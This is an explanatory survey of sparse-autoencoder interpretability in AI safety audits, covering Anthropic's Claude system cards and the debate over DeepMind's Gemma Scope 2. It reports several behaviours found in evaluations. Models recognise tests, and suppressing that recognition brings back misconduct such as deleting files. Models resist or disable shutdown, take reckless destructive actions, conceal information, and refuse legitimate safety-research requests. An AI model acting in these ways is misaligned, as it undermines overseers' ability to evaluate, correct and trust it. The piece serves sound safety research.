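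Someone still had to pick these latents out of the lists, because the top ten for the honeypots also included latents for word fragments, JSON field names and JavaScript code. On ordinary chat questions, the largest changes mostly concerned the formatting of the conversation. Some latents had become less active on the honeypots, including one for mystical and often harmful AI personas, which Anthropic took as a hint that the model's alignment had really improved. The researchers found no latents for deception or secrecy in the comparison, but warned that this did not rule out strategic deception.

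They also compared models without an SAE, using a method called logit diff amplification that Aranguri and McGrath had developed at Goodfire. The method exaggerates the difference between a new model's next-token scores, called logits, and an old one's:

amplified score = new + α × (new − old)

If a token scores 2 in the new model and 1 in the old one, setting α to 1 adds the difference to the new model's score, raising it to 3. When the researchers amplified the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4 this way, the resulting text mentioned testing more often, and often earlier. This is independent evidence for the SAE result, and it doesn't involve reading a list of latents.

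### Suppressing the recognition

The researchers then checked whether recognising a test affected the model's behaviour. They collected 14 directions that might represent this recognition. Ten were SAE latents, the four above and six more with labels such as "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. For one, they took the activation on the last token of a sentence describing an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" and subtracted the activation on the last token of a sentence describing an AI having a conversation with a user. The difference is a direction that should represent testing. The researchers then steered against each of the 14 directions in turn, at every token, and tuned the strength by hand to get the largest effect that left the model coherent.

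Suppressing any of the 14 directions made Sonnet 4.5 mention testing significantly less often on the honeypots. Suppressing some of them also brought back bad behaviour, at a rate of 8–9% for the most effective direction and 0–5% for most of the others. Ten randomly chosen SAE latents, suppressed at the same strength, reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no bad behaviour, so the effect did not come merely from disturbing the model.

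In the compliance-scan scenario, the unsteered model had refused to delete the files and had not mentioned a test. With the testing direction suppressed, the model did its routine work and then deleted them. Anthropic saw this as suggestive evidence that the unsteered model had recognized the test without saying so. However, the steered model deleted the files without writing any reasoning, which is unusual when a model misbehaves without steering, so the steering may instead have made it less thoughtful.

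Suppression had little or no effect on other tests. It produced one or a few bad actions in 50 research-sabotage scenarios, where the unsteered model had always mentioned testing and never misbehaved, and none in the financial-crime scenarios. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive, and with some directions suppressed it misbehaved on the honeypots more often than Sonnet 4 had. The researchers concluded that the improvement during training was partly real and partly due to the model recognizing tests.

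The 8% figure is the highest result from 14 attempts on one set of artificial scenarios, so it should not be treated as the rate at which Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in real use. Subtracting a direction can also overshoot. If an activation extends 2 units along the testing direction and the researchers subtract 3, the result is −1, which may represent the situation as real more strongly than the model ever would in normal use. A direction could also represent something besides recognition of tests. If it partly represented ethical behaviour, suppressing it would cause bad behaviour directly, rather than by removing the model's recognition of tests. The researchers thought this unlikely, since neither the contrasting prompts nor the texts that activate the latents refer to good or bad conduct, but they could not rule it out.

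The researchers also checked how well the four main latents predicted the model's behaviour without steering. They sampled ten responses to each honeypot from the earlier snapshot, because the finished model mentioned testing too often to leave enough responses that didn't. Among the snapshot's responses that did not mention testing, the latents distinguished good behaviour from bad better than chance, but only weakly. Recognition of tests, as far as these latents measure it, therefore explains only a small part of why the snapshot behaved well in some responses and badly in others.

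### Latents and contrasting prompts compared

The Sonnet 4.5 audit did not show that SAE latents were better than directions derived from contrasting prompts at suppressing the model's recognition that it was being tested. In a separate experiment, an AI auditor ran 50 multi-turn investigations of the steered model. Two directions stood out for increasing several types of concerning behaviour: the SAE latent for fake or suspicious content, and the contrasting-prompt direction for fictional as opposed to real scenarios. With the latent suppressed, the model trained a classifier on user data marked "do not use" while acknowledging that this broke the rules. Most of the bad behaviour, including this example, consisted of the model going along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios rather than pursuing harmful goals of its own.

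The comparison between the SAE directions and the contrasting-prompt directions is rough. The researchers gave all the SAE directions the same length but left the contrasting-prompt directions at their different natural lengths. The two groups were also not independent, because the researchers had found some of the six additional latents by looking for ones that pointed the same way as the contrasting-prompt directions.

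The SAE made its distinctive contribution earlier, when it ranked fakeness first among the changes on the honeypots without anyone specifying that concept. This is the kind of discovery that Nanda and Marks still hoped for from SAEs. But the researchers did not need the SAE to notice the problem, since the model's suspicions appeared in plain English in its output. Once they had a hypothesis, they could use a pair of short sentences to find a direction about as useful as the best latent, with almost no compute.

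Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 despite these findings. Even with the most effective suppression, the finished model did no worse overall than Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1, and Anthropic still judged it very likely one of the most trustworthy models available. The findings did change how the company interpreted its own test scores, and the company recommended making white-box audits a standard part of safety evaluation before release.

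Anthropic also became more cautious about the tests themselves. It declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, from a set of blackmail, murder and framing scenarios. Anthropic explained in the system card, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that Haiku's written output had often identified these scenarios as tests, and that the model had probably also recognised them without stating it. Anthropic needed only the written output to make this decision.

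### Claude Opus 4.5

For Claude Opus 4.5, its next large model, Anthropic removed the parts of training that it suspected of teaching models to recognise tests, according to the model's *System Card* (2025), published in November. Unlike Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 never trained on scenarios very similar to the honeypots. An early snapshot of Opus 4.5 mentioned testing less than Sonnet 4.5 did, but by the end of training the rate was about the same.

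The researchers repeated the suppression experiments on Opus 4.5, using directions from both SAE latents and contrasting prompts. Bad behaviour rose modestly in the automated audits, but suppressing random latents had a similar but weaker effect, so part of the rise probably came from disturbing the model. In the blackmail scenarios, suppressing a few of the directions increased bad behaviour slightly, while suppressing random ones did not. On tests of sycophancy and of cooperation in deceiving users, suppressing some directions made the model behave worse, suppressing others made it behave better, and suppressing random latents sometimes had as large an effect. Anthropic inferred that recognising tests influenced Opus 4.5 less than it had Sonnet 4.5, although the directions and tests differed. It also stopped relying on the blackmail and sabotage scenarios as its main evidence about misaligned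 agents.

SAEs were more useful for explaining an incident in which an early snapshot of Opus 4.5 appeared to hide bad news about Anthropic. An auditing agent had asked the model what it was curious about, and the model searched the web for news about interpretability. The agent supplied fake results reporting that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model did not mention this to the user and instead described encouraging progress in the field.

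The team examined the transcript with an SAE of about 3 million latents. A latent for prompt injections, which are instructions or claims planted to manipulate a model, was active on the search results. Just before the reply, two more latents became active, one for ignoring prompt injections and one for "holding back one's true thoughts". Most likely, then, Anthropic had trained the model to disregard planted text, and the model was doing so here. The last latent suggested that, as an unwelcome side effect, the model represented its silence as concealment from the user.

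The researchers then tracked these latents across a random sample of transcripts from reinforcement learning. They found the same combination in several other cases, including one where the model ignored a planted instruction to write in capitals. They said this pattern called for research into better training against prompt injection. But they got much the same account of the original incident with a method that needs no SAE. When they had the model continue the transcript as a document analysing the conversation, it often identified the search results as fabricated, and in 12 of 30 analyses it acknowledged that the reply might count as uncooperative or deceptive.

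In a second finding, a latent for fraud and deception was active when users asked the model to play a human character, even for harmless customer service practice. The model may have been checking whether the role-play was deceptive, or it may have classified role-play itself as deceptive. Anthropic could not tell which from the list of active latents, a limitation shared by many of these results, but it recommended explaining to models when role-play is acceptable.

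### Claude Opus 4.6 and models that describe activations

By February 2026, SAEs were one of several tools in the audit. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also made heavy use of activation oracles, following an approach that Karvonen and other researchers had published in December 2025. The team built one by fine-tuning an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 to describe its own activations in words.

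For example, the researchers gave the oracle the activation at the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It described a children's rhyme whose next line would probably involve a rabbit. Anthropic had found the same planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs built from latents. An oracle can describe how several concepts fit together, so researchers don't have to sort through thousands of active latents and infer the connections from their labels. But its descriptions also contain guesses, such as that the rhyme was informal internet content, possibly from between 2015 and 2020. And because an oracle outputs only text, it doesn't give researchers a direction they can suppress to test a claim.

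In one case, a tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported that the tool had returned 491. Latents for bugs and deception were active in the transcript, which made the researchers wonder whether the model was lying.

Anthropic's researchers then made an attribution graph, using a form of crosscoder as the sparse dictionary. It showed that the tool's output favoured 492, but that a stronger influence came from the user's question, where the model had already worked out 491 before calling the tool. The false report therefore seemed to result from the model copying its own earlier calculation, not from a plan to deceive. After the model had written 491, though, latents for deception became active, and the oracle described a deceptive response in progress. Anthropic concluded that the model had made the error innocently and then represented it as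 misleading.

This is the clearest case in the Claude cards of a sparse dictionary changing an interpretation, and it also shows that an active latent can mislead. A researcher who looked only at the deception latents could have reported deliberate lying. The graph showed the order of events and a cause. The evidence would be even stronger if the researchers had suppressed the precomputed answer and checked whether the model then reported 492, but they did not describe such a test.

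An attribution graph also helped explain why, during training, the model repeatedly calculated that the area of a triangle was 24 but kept writing 48. The graph traced the 48 to a latent for saying that number, which was active while the model was still reading the question. This fitted the researchers' suspicion that the model had memorised the wrong answer because training had mistakenly rewarded it. Latents for panic and embarrassed self-correction were active in many such episodes, and Anthropic discussed them in its assessment of the model's welfare.

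The SAE and the oracle often led to the same conclusion. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. One user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. An SAE latent for Russia was active by the word "next", and at the same token the oracle described the text as Russian. In this case, either tool alone would have shown that the model had inferred the user's language early. In the wider study of five transcripts in five languages, the researchers searched the oracle's descriptions for keywords.

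Both tools also supported the explanation that the model refused some requests for help with safety research because it mistook them for attacks. In one case, a user asked for software to make tests look more realistic, and Opus 4.6 refused, claiming that this would undermine safety evaluations. The claim made so little sense that the researchers suspected the model was hiding its real reason. But latents for harmful and deceptive requests were already active on the user's message, and no new latents for concealment appeared when the model gave its reason. By then, Anthropic had cut the refusal rate on safety research requests from around 60% in the Claude 4.5 models to 14%.

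#### Searching for known concerns

For Opus 4.6, the team also used its SAE to flag concepts it had chosen beforehand. An automated pipeline generated pairs of contrasting texts for concepts such as deception, distress and awareness of tests, then selected the latents that distinguished the texts in each pair. The researchers monitored these groups of latents on a fraction of the post-training transcripts, and a Claude model filtered the transcripts that triggered them.

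One group of latents for test awareness produced true positives in about 1 in 1,000 reinforcement-learning transcripts. Some of these transcripts came from an exercise meant to stop the model from being swept along by an increasingly emotional conversation. In others the task was broken, as when the model had to query an empty database or prove a false theorem. The latents can therefore help a developer find training exercises that look artificial. But the model had usually also stated its suspicion in these transcripts, so a text search might have found most of them.

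In its suppression experiments on Opus 4.6, Anthropic derived the directions only from contrasting prompts, not from SAE latents. Suppressing the direction that distinguishes testing from conversation moderately increased bad behaviour in the automated audits, mainly cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts. This raised Opus 4.6's rate of bad behaviour above the unsteered rates for Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but not above the rate for Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing the other directions had much less effect, and rates on the blackmail and sabotage tests stayed near zero.

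Good behaviour under suppression in these experiments is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model may still have recognised the test without saying so. The researchers applied the activation oracle to 50 random tokens from each blackmail transcript and counted a transcript as showing silent recognition if any of the descriptions mentioned a test. Suppression almost eliminated spoken recognition and substantially reduced silent recognition, but silent recognition remained fairly common by this measure. Counting a transcript based on one description in 50 probably produces some false alarms.

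Comparing training snapshots had led to the main discovery in Sonnet 4.5, but this time it turned up nothing alarming. Over training, latents for AI in science fiction became less active on the blackmail and sabotage tests. As Anthropic had intended, latents for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on honesty tests, as did latents for scepticism about the supernatural on sycophancy tests.

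### Outside checks and the later 2026 models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which trains the models, chooses the latents, writes the tests and decides what to publish. Outsiders cannot repeat the SAE experiments because they do not have Claude's activations, but they can test its behaviour, and such tests supported the white-box results on one important point. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with around 11% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. But when asked which of two conversations was a test, the snapshot was right 80% of the time, compared with 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 72% for Opus 4.5, so a model that mentions tests less often may be better at recognising them.

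Apollo Research, which also had early access to Opus 4.6, found no egregious misalignment, but the model talked about being tested so often that Apollo gave no formal assessment. Apollo thought it would need substantial further experiments to learn much about the model's alignment, and it did not have time to run them. Anthropic's white-box work had not solved the problem of test awareness for an outside evaluator.

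In April 2026, Anthropic used white-box methods to monitor Claude Mythos Preview for deception, manipulation and signs that it recognized tests. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of these methods, reports that the team trained an SAE on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to estimate which latents mattered causally. It lists latents for strategic manipulation, avoiding suspicion, and guilt and shame over wrongdoing. The gradients address the weakness that the Opus 4.6 tool case exposed, but like OpenAI's attribution method, they give only estimates.

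Anthropic used these methods on Claude Opus 4.7 later the same month. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of being in a test, deceptive behaviour reportedly rose more sharply than in any earlier Claude model. Anthropic considered this moderately concerning. As with Sonnet 4.5, the white-box result made the behavioural scores less reassuring but did not change the decision to release the model.

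In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals while aware that they were transgressive. Behaviour alone could hardly have established that awareness, because a model that misunderstood its permissions might act the same way. Anthropic credited the finding to its "interpretability analyses", a phrase that covers activation oracles and other tools as well as SAEs. As Karvonen and colleagues warned, a finding about what a model believed does not show that the belief affected its actions.

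A LessWrong post, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, criticised Anthropic's assessment of another 2026 model on related grounds. It argued that the card underestimated the model's recognition of tests, and that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses whatever the model does not write down. It also noted that most of the evaluators were models from the same family, so their agreement might reflect shared assumptions. This problem affects white-box audits too, because Claude models label latents, filter flagged transcripts and grade the oracles' descriptions. The post concluded that some of the verdicts were more confident than the methods justified, not that Opus 4.8 was unsafe.

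### Turn-averaged SAEs

The audits also showed that SAEs produce too much output to read easily. An SAE has active latents at every token, so even a short transcript can produce thousands of activations, and a longer one millions. Many of them concern grammar or particular words. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, called SAEs valuable for studying safety-relevant behaviour in Anthropic's models but said that reading transcripts this way was still unwieldy, even with techniques like the contrasting texts used for Opus 4.6.

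Their answer, developed in the Anthropic Fellows programme, was to train an SAE on whole turns of a conversation. For a turn of *n* tokens with activations x₁ to xₙ, they take the average:

x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

The SAE then learns to rebuild x̄ from a few latents. If a reply has 500 tokens and each SAE uses 50 active latents per input, an ordinary SAE gives 25,000 activations for the reply, while a turn-averaged one gives 50.

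The team trained both kinds of SAE on the middle layer of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, an open model, using a public chat dataset. In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the assistant wrongly answered 95. The most active latents in the ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic. The most active latent in the turn-averaged SAE was about incorrect answers to number puzzles, which is what an auditor would want to know. Der and colleagues reported that the improvement held for turns 150 times longer than the average training turn.

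They also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the two kinds of SAE. In a discrimination test, it had to pick the right turn out of ten using the latents. It succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged latents and 95% with ordinary ones, which often reveal a specific word or phrase from the text. In a coverage test, it judged the turn-averaged set the more complete description of a turn 77% of the time.

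An auditor with many transcripts to read may well find a short, relevant summary worth the loss of some detail. But averaging dilutes brief events. A latent that would reach a strength of 10 on only one of 500 tokens contributes 10/500, or 0.02, to the average, whereas one with a strength of 1 on every token contributes 1. If a model represents its reply as deceptive for only a moment, the turn-averaged SAE could easily miss it. Der and colleagues presented the work as preliminary, and it would take a controlled test like *AuditBench*, rather than a language model's preference, to show that auditors would find more problems.

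## December 2025: Google DeepMind's second account, and Gemma Scope 2

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues had hoped to explain their thinking about SAEs in more detail. The explanation came on 1 December, in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Eighteen days later, the same team released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of sparse dictionaries with over a trillion parameters in total. The release was consistent with the essay, because the team still thought SAEs were good for discovering unexpected things about a model. But the team no longer aimed for a complete account of how a network works, and it doubted that designing better SAEs was a good use of most researchers' time.

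### Why the team changed its approach

The team's main goal is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most tasks, to turn out well. It wants its research to be useful within about ten years and gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five. Reverse-engineering whole networks was supposed to serve this goal, but the team admitted that it had mostly pursued understanding for its own sake.

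Researchers can work for months on something interesting without getting closer to what they want. To guard against this, the team starts from a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would matter for AGI, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. It then chooses a proxy task that it can measure on today's models. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the North Star.

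Proxy tasks include not only benchmarks but also Anthropic's auditing game and predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively. Proxy tasks can be misleading. For example, a lie detector that only flags a model writing "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

By this standard, the team thought it had made serious mistakes with SAEs in 2024. It had measured progress by how well an SAE reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. New designs improved the score, but nobody knew how low the error had to be, or what an SAE with 15% error could do that one with 20% could not. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024. The team learned more once it tried SAEs on tasks such as probing and unlearning, even though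 the SAEs mostly did badly.

It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, prefilling, steering and probing. Google DeepMind had already favoured "simple techniques like probing over fancy ones like SAEs" in a hiring post.

The essay's main example is a study of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solving maths problems in a command-line terminal. The researchers told the model that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown before it had finished them all. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and let the shutdown happen. When the researchers added that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied, so they did not examine its activations. This explanation may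 not cover every model, since Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification.

Finally, complete reverse-engineering still looked very far off. The reconstruction error of sparse dictionaries showed no sign of going away. Removing part of a network can give misleading results because other parts compensate, an effect called self-repair. Newer models write long chains of reasoning and use tools, which makes their computations much more complicated. The team suspected that some clear structure drives the main features of a network's behaviour, alongside a long tail of messy rules of thumb. Its successes had come from studying the clear structure, and it was willing to leave the rest unexplained.

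This rules out enumerative safety. In a companion post, Google DeepMind said it wanted evidence about particular incidents instead of proof that a model is safe. For example, if a model put a security hole in important code, researchers would try to find out whether the model was scheming or confused.

### What the team thought SAEs were good for

The team called SAEs "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery", meaning they can find things nobody had thought to look for. It thought researchers who already know what they want to study would do better to collect examples and build a probe or steering vector from them.

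Its best example of discovery came from Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, whom the team supervised. While using SAEs to study why models make things up, they found latents that seemed to track whether the model had any information about the person or thing being discussed. Steering with these latents could make the model invent an answer when it would otherwise have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to an easy question. The team thought the connection between the latents and refusing to answer was unlikely to be trivial, because the search that found them had nothing to do with refusal, although many directions might disrupt a model's answers in this way.

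The team also cited the planned rhymes in Claude and the hidden objective in Anthropic's auditing game. The auditing game is weaker support, since the team noted that some of the solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search". The team acknowledged one exception to its verdict, a finding by Nguyen and colleagues that SAEs seemed better for building classifiers that detect personal information, although not on English-only data.

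The essay claimed that SAEs do worse than other methods when researchers already know what they are looking for. It based this partly on Anthropic's results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and said that the best way to suppress the model's recognition that it was being tested was a direction from a single pair of prompts. That overstates Anthropic's results, in which the best SAE latent did about as well.

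The companion post still listed SAEs among the tools for generating explanations of a model's behaviour. It also described a way to use them without access to the model under study. Jiang and colleagues ran an open model on answers from Grok 4 and other leading chatbots, then applied SAEs to the open model's activations. They found that Grok 4 was unusually cautious.

### The defence of ambitious interpretability

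Four days after the DeepMind essay, Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on the GPT-4 SAE, defended the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He was giving his own opinion, not OpenAI's.

Gao compared testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment reveals a little, and a programmer can go a long time without noticing a wrong assumption that a debugger would expose at once. Understanding the mechanism would help most with questions such as whether a model is scheming, where competing explanations may predict the same behaviour. He also expected AGI to look very different from current models, and researchers who know why a safety technique works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

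He thought ambitious research had good feedback too. One test is to write explanations of when each feature is active, replace the real activations with those the explanations predict, and check whether the model performs as well as before. Another is to disable everything outside a proposed circuit and see whether the behaviour survives. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to use weaker tests for now. Such tests can show whether an explanation is accurate, but not how accurate it must be to help catch a scheming model. The DeepMind team had the same problem with reconstruction error.

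As evidence of progress, Gao pointed to OpenAI's recent work on sparse circuits. A 2022 paper had used more than 1,500 channels (over two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each) to explain one simple behaviour. OpenAI could now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but only in new models trained to be easier to interpret. Gao accepted that the approach could not itself scale to the largest models. SAEs played little part in his argument, so someone can share his ambition and still agree with DeepMind about them.

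One commenter replied that no person could fully understand a large model, because it has learned too much detail about the world. Even answering one question perfectly, they said, would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in the network. The commenter did not see why Gao's goal was ambitious rather than pragmatic if Gao only wanted better-supported answers.

Another commenter thought pragmatic methods would reach a limit. If developers use a warning signal to correct a model, they give it an incentive to hide the signal, whereas understanding the cause might let them fix the underlying problem. This only helps if full understanding comes in time, which the commenter thought was plausible. They were willing to call an approach promising if it might produce useful results after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

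### Curiosity and baselines

Other critics objected to choosing research by its expected payoff. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) uses the example of Galileo, who demonstrated his telescope to the Venetian Senate by spotting distant ships, then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, because he hoped to inform the great scientific debates of his time. Bau agreed and revised the passage. The revision brings his example closer to the DeepMind team's advice.

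The team thought the field already did too much undirected research because researchers enjoy it. It conceded that such research might well produce the most important breakthroughs, and its members disagreed about how much to do. The team advised researchers to explore freely for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, and then find a proxy task to test what they had learned.

The DeepMind team's favourite example, Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5, did not follow this advice. According to Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, it began with someone wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result but not for guiding the search. The DeepMind team thought his group could work this way because it had excellent judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

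*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that judging interpretability against black-box baselines rewards work that improves a score, whether or not it produces understanding. The team answered that a proxy task can test understanding directly, as an auditing game does.

Simple methods may also work less well on future models. A commenter pointed out that prefilling works partly because current models do not detect it, and expected it to work less well on smarter ones. *AuditBench* later tested models trained to resist prefilling, and black-box tools still did best, though these models were much less capable than the ones the commenter was worried about.

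*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, from later in December, proposes training AI assistants to interpret models. In one version, an encoder compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder answers questions about the model using only that list. The list is sparse so that people can inspect it, not because sparsity is meant to undo superposition. Sparse dictionaries could therefore remain useful to people who have given up on finding a model's true features.

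### What Gemma Scope 2 contains

Gemma Scope 2 covers all of Gemma 3, Google's family of open-weight models, which have 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports that the project involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters, about 37 times as many as the largest Gemma 3 model has. The team believed Gemma Scope 2 was the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab.

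The technical paper, by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), also titled *Gemma Scope 2*, describes four kinds of dictionary:

| Dictionary | Gemma 3 models | Layers | Latents per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | all sizes | every layer, at three sites | about 16,000 or 256,000, with up to 1 million at four layers |
| Transcoders | all sizes | every layer | about 16,000 or 256,000, with more options at four layers |
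| Crosscoders | all sizes | four layers together | about 64,000 to 1 million |
| Cross-layer transcoders | 270M and 1B only | all layers together | about 256,000 or 512,000 |

The three sites are the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP. All the dictionaries come in versions for the base and chat models. The crosscoders cover four layers of one model, rather than comparing two models. Each latent reads one layer and can write to that layer and the later ones.

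Only the two smallest models have cross-layer transcoders, probably because these take so much compute to train. Each layer's latents write to that layer and every later one, so an 18-layer model needs 171 decoder matrices (18 × 19 / 2), compared with 18 for separate transcoders. To save time, McDougall and colleagues initialized the multi-layer dictionaries with latents from trained single-layer ones, skipping any that closely resembled a latent already chosen.

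Several changes to the training deal with defects that the team had discussed in March:

- Matryoshka training requires the first part of the list of latents to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. A general latent for words beginning with S then has a reason to stay active on "short", even if a later latent covers that word, which reduces absorption.
- A stronger version of the penalty on frequent latents that the team had tried in March eliminated all those that fired on more than 10% of tokens. Automated scoring suggested that rarer latents were somewhat easier to interpret.
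- For the chat models, the team fine-tuned the base-model dictionaries on conversations that included Gemma's own replies, which the first Gemma Scope had lacked.

Most of the sparsity penalty now depends on the gap between the number of active latents, *L*, and a target, *T*:

λ × (2 / T) × (L − T)²

With a target of 100, the penalty is zero if 100 latents are active and 50λ if 150 are. Researchers can therefore choose a level of sparsity directly, instead of adjusting λ until they get the one they want.

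The team also released transcoders with a skip connection, a matrix *W* that passes the input straight to the output:

ŷ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + Wx

Suppose an MLP with a single input x computes 0.5x + ReLU(x − 2). If *W* is 0.5, the skip connection handles the first term, and the transcoder needs only one latent, active when x is above 2. Without the skip connection, latents would also have to represent the linear term. In an example attribution graph for Gemma 3 1B, skip connections reduced the number of latents needed to account for a given share of the influence on the output. This makes the graph more compact, but not necessarily more faithful to the model.

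### How the release fits the essay

McDougall and colleagues evaluated the dictionaries mostly on reconstruction, firing frequency and automated interpretability scores, rather than on the practical tests that the essay called for. They noted that the field had no agreed measure of a good SAE, and listed comparisons with simple baselines among the open problems they hoped others would take up. They wrote that their team was interested in large-scale circuit analysis and in debugging strange behaviour, but "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures".

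So the team had not changed its mind about SAE research since March. It applied existing designs at large scale so that others could use the results. Having trained dictionaries available also affects which methods count as simple. According to the essay, anyone who already has trained cross-layer transcoders and can easily make attribution graphs should treat them as a standard tool. Trying a finished dictionary takes far less compute than training one.

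In the announcement, the team credited the first Gemma Scope with enabling safety research on hallucination, secrets that models know, and safer training. For the training work, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang removed directions for unwanted concepts from a model's activations during fine-tuning, which could prevent emergent misalignment without changing the training data. The work on secrets is weaker evidence that SAEs are useful, since the essay says that prefilling turned out to be the best way to extract the secrets.

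In 2026 Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Gemma Scope transcoders for Gemma 3 with ordinary neurons. They found that much of the transcoders' activity copied single neurons, so following the DeepMind team's own advice would mean trying the neurons first.

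## 2026: testing the claim that safety researchers cooled on sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research lower priority, then released the largest public collection of sparse dictionaries, so its actions could be evidence for or against the claim. "Cooled" can mean several things, and the evidence is much stronger for some meanings than for others.

### Who said it, and in what words

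The claim implies that interest in SAEs was once high, and there is good evidence that it was. In *How the AI safety technical landscape has changed*, a discussion of changes since September 2023, Nanda said SAEs were "now a really big deal in mech interp" (mechanistic interpretability). In the abstract of a conference talk, *Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), he called them a big focus of recent work.

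A 2025 blog post by agarriga states the claim most bluntly in its title, *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*. The post describes meeting people who said SAEs don't work and implied that agarriga should work on something else. agarriga considered this an overcorrection, even though SAEs had not helped in agarriga's earlier research on small recurrent networks.

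According to agarriga, doubts had been growing for a while. Lee Sharkey's group gave up on SAEs because of its theoretical views about what concepts in transformers are, and began decomposing a model's weights instead of its activations. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs with automatic interpretation seemed to work about as well on randomly initialised models as on trained ones, though agarriga attributed this mostly to automatic interpretation. The turning point seemed to be DeepMind's March 2025 post. agarriga overstated the team's decision by saying it had stopped work on SAEs and started on probes, when it had deprioritised only fundamental SAE research.

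Christopher Potts of Stanford, whose group built *AxBench*, is a critic of SAEs but also thinks opinion swung too far. In June 2026 he answered a paper defending SAE steering with a comic song, annotated at length, about the rivalry between SAEs and causal methods. In his account, people treated SAEs as the whole of interpretability from May 2024, when Anthropic demonstrated its Golden Gate Bridge latent, until March 2025. He had complained in August 2024 that the field was converging on SAEs without a record of success. He says most negative results had little effect until influential insiders began to criticise the method, and then attitudes changed abruptly. He compares this to concluding that carpentry is useless after learning that jigsaws are only good for curves.

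### Four claims in one

People who say that safety researchers cooled on SAEs could mean any of four things:

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people work on improving SAEs | Falling staff numbers, established teams leaving | Steady or rising numbers, new designs from other teams |
| Fewer people expect a complete decomposition | Former supporters giving up the goal | Research plans that still depend on SAEs for a full account of a model |
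| Fewer people use SAEs as a tool | Auditors replacing them with other methods | Researchers training new SAEs for new models and using them in audits |
| SAEs have a smaller share of interpretability work | Other methods growing faster | SAE work growing as fast as the field |

The share of interpretability researchers working on SAEs can fall even as their number grows. If 30 of 100 researchers worked on SAEs one year and 75 of 300 did the next, the share would fall from 30% to 25% while the number more than doubled.

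The answer also depends on whether transcoders and crosscoders count as SAEs. Potts wrote that Anthropic seemed to abandon SAEs for these related methods in March 2025. But Anthropic trained ordinary SAEs for its pre-release audits from September 2025, so it had not abandoned SAEs even if the term excludes transcoders and crosscoders. Potts thinks the methods all assume that a sparse replacement can be faithful enough to explain the original model, and much of his criticism applies to all of them.

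The definition of "sparse autoencoder" matters most when counting people and papers. The 2025 paper *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* is a sign of cooling if only SAEs count, but of activity if related methods such as transcoders are included. The definition matters less when assessing hope for a complete decomposition, because DeepMind's team was sceptical of transcoders and crosscoders too.

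### Staffing estimates

The only field-wide figures come from a yearly survey of research agendas. In the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Sparse Coding* entry for 2025, the reviewers estimated that 50 to 100 full-time equivalents worked on the method, including transcoders and crosscoders. The previous edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), gave an estimate of 10 to 50 for sparse coding. The 2023 edition had no separate entry for it, but Gavin, one of the compilers, put "ambitious mech interp", which covered several kinds of work, at "80?".

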